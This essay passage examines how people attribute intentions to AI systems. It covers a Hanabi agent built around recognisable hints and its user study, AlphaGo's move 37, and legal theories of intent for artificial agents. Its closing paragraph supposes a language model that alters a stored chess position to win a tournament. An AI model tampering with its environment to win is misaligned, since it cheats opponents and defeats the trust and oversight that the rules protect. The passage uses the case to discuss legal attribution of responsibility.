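Observers can attribute intentions to a player more accurately if its designer builds it to be understood. Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba did this in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and work together to play the cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5. A player may use a turn to give a hint, which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number, but hints are limited.

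The agent first assigns an intention to each of its partner's cards: the partner should play it, discard it, be free to discard it, or keep it. It then predicts what the partner would do after each possible hint. It assumes that people expect a hint to be relevant and unambiguous, an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. The agent rejects any hint that would lead the partner to play or discard the wrong card, and scores the others by how many of its intentions they would fulfil.

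Suppose the partner's only red card is a 2, which can be played now, and the partner also holds a green 2, which cannot. The agent rejects a hint about 2s because the partner might play the green one. It gives a hint about red instead, which identifies only the playable card. Here an observer who says the agent gave the hint to get the red 2 played is describing a step in the program.

Eger and colleagues tested three agents with 224 people, who played 1,211 games. The first was an earlier agent whose hints gave information that might have no immediate use. The second chose hints in the way just described, and the third also interpreted its partner's hints that way. In their first games, people scored significantly higher with the second agent than with the first. The third agent's advantage over the first was uncertain in first games but clear across all games.

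These results show that intentions a partner can recognise improve cooperation, but not that people can tell which agents have them. People who rated their agent's play as more intentional also tended to rate it as more skilful (rank correlation 0.52) and to like playing with it more (0.45). The paper does not report that people rated the agents designed around intentions as more intentional than the earlier agent. Good results may have made any of the three agents look purposeful.

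### Move 37

The best-known attribution of this kind followed a move that was both skilful and surprising. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, where professional players would hardly have considered playing. One commentator at first thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, whom AlphaGo had beaten the year before, said it was not a human move and called it beautiful. AlphaGo won the game, and Lee later said the move had convinced him that the program was creative and not merely calculating probabilities.

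AlphaGo's designers could check how it had chosen the move. Its policy network, trained on human games, gave a probability of about one in 10,000 that a person would play there. The search selected the move anyway because it rated the positions that followed as favourable. AlphaGo therefore played the move for its expected effect on the game's result, which supports the observers who saw a purpose in it. It did not set out to surprise Lee or to be original, because its calculation included neither surprise nor originality.

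Deep Blue's strange move in 1997, by contrast, came from a bug. Observers could tell the calculated move from the accidental one only with a record of how each program had chosen its move.

### Intent as a legal tool

Courts often have to attribute intentions without any such record. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that courts can do this for artificial agents because legal intent has never been simply a report on someone's inner states. They describe it as a tool for deciding when an act has legal effect, who is to blame and who must bear a risk.

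Their leading example is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 American case. Zehmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale, whatever he had privately intended, because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to think he was serious. Criminal courts pay more attention to the accused's state of mind, but they too usually infer it from circumstances, and they convict companies, which have no minds. American statutes also recognise contracts made by "electronic agents" even when nobody reviews the transaction, because the decision to use the program supplies the intent the law requires.

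Gervais and Nay reject the view that artificial agents must be legal persons before their conduct can count as intentional. They would treat the conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and assign responsibility to the people or companies behind it. In the Quoine case, by contrast, the court asked what the programmer had known and intended when writing the trading program. Gervais and Nay's approach guards against the effect Stuart and Kneer observed, in which users seemed less responsible when their machines were more sophisticated.

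A chess federation could adopt the same approach. Suppose a company enters a language model in a tournament and the model alters the stored position to win. The federation could treat the alteration as deliberate cheating, cancel the result and penalise the company, because other players need to be able to trust the board. It would not have to examine the model's activations or believe its explanation, so the ruling would not be evidence that the model had intended to cheat.
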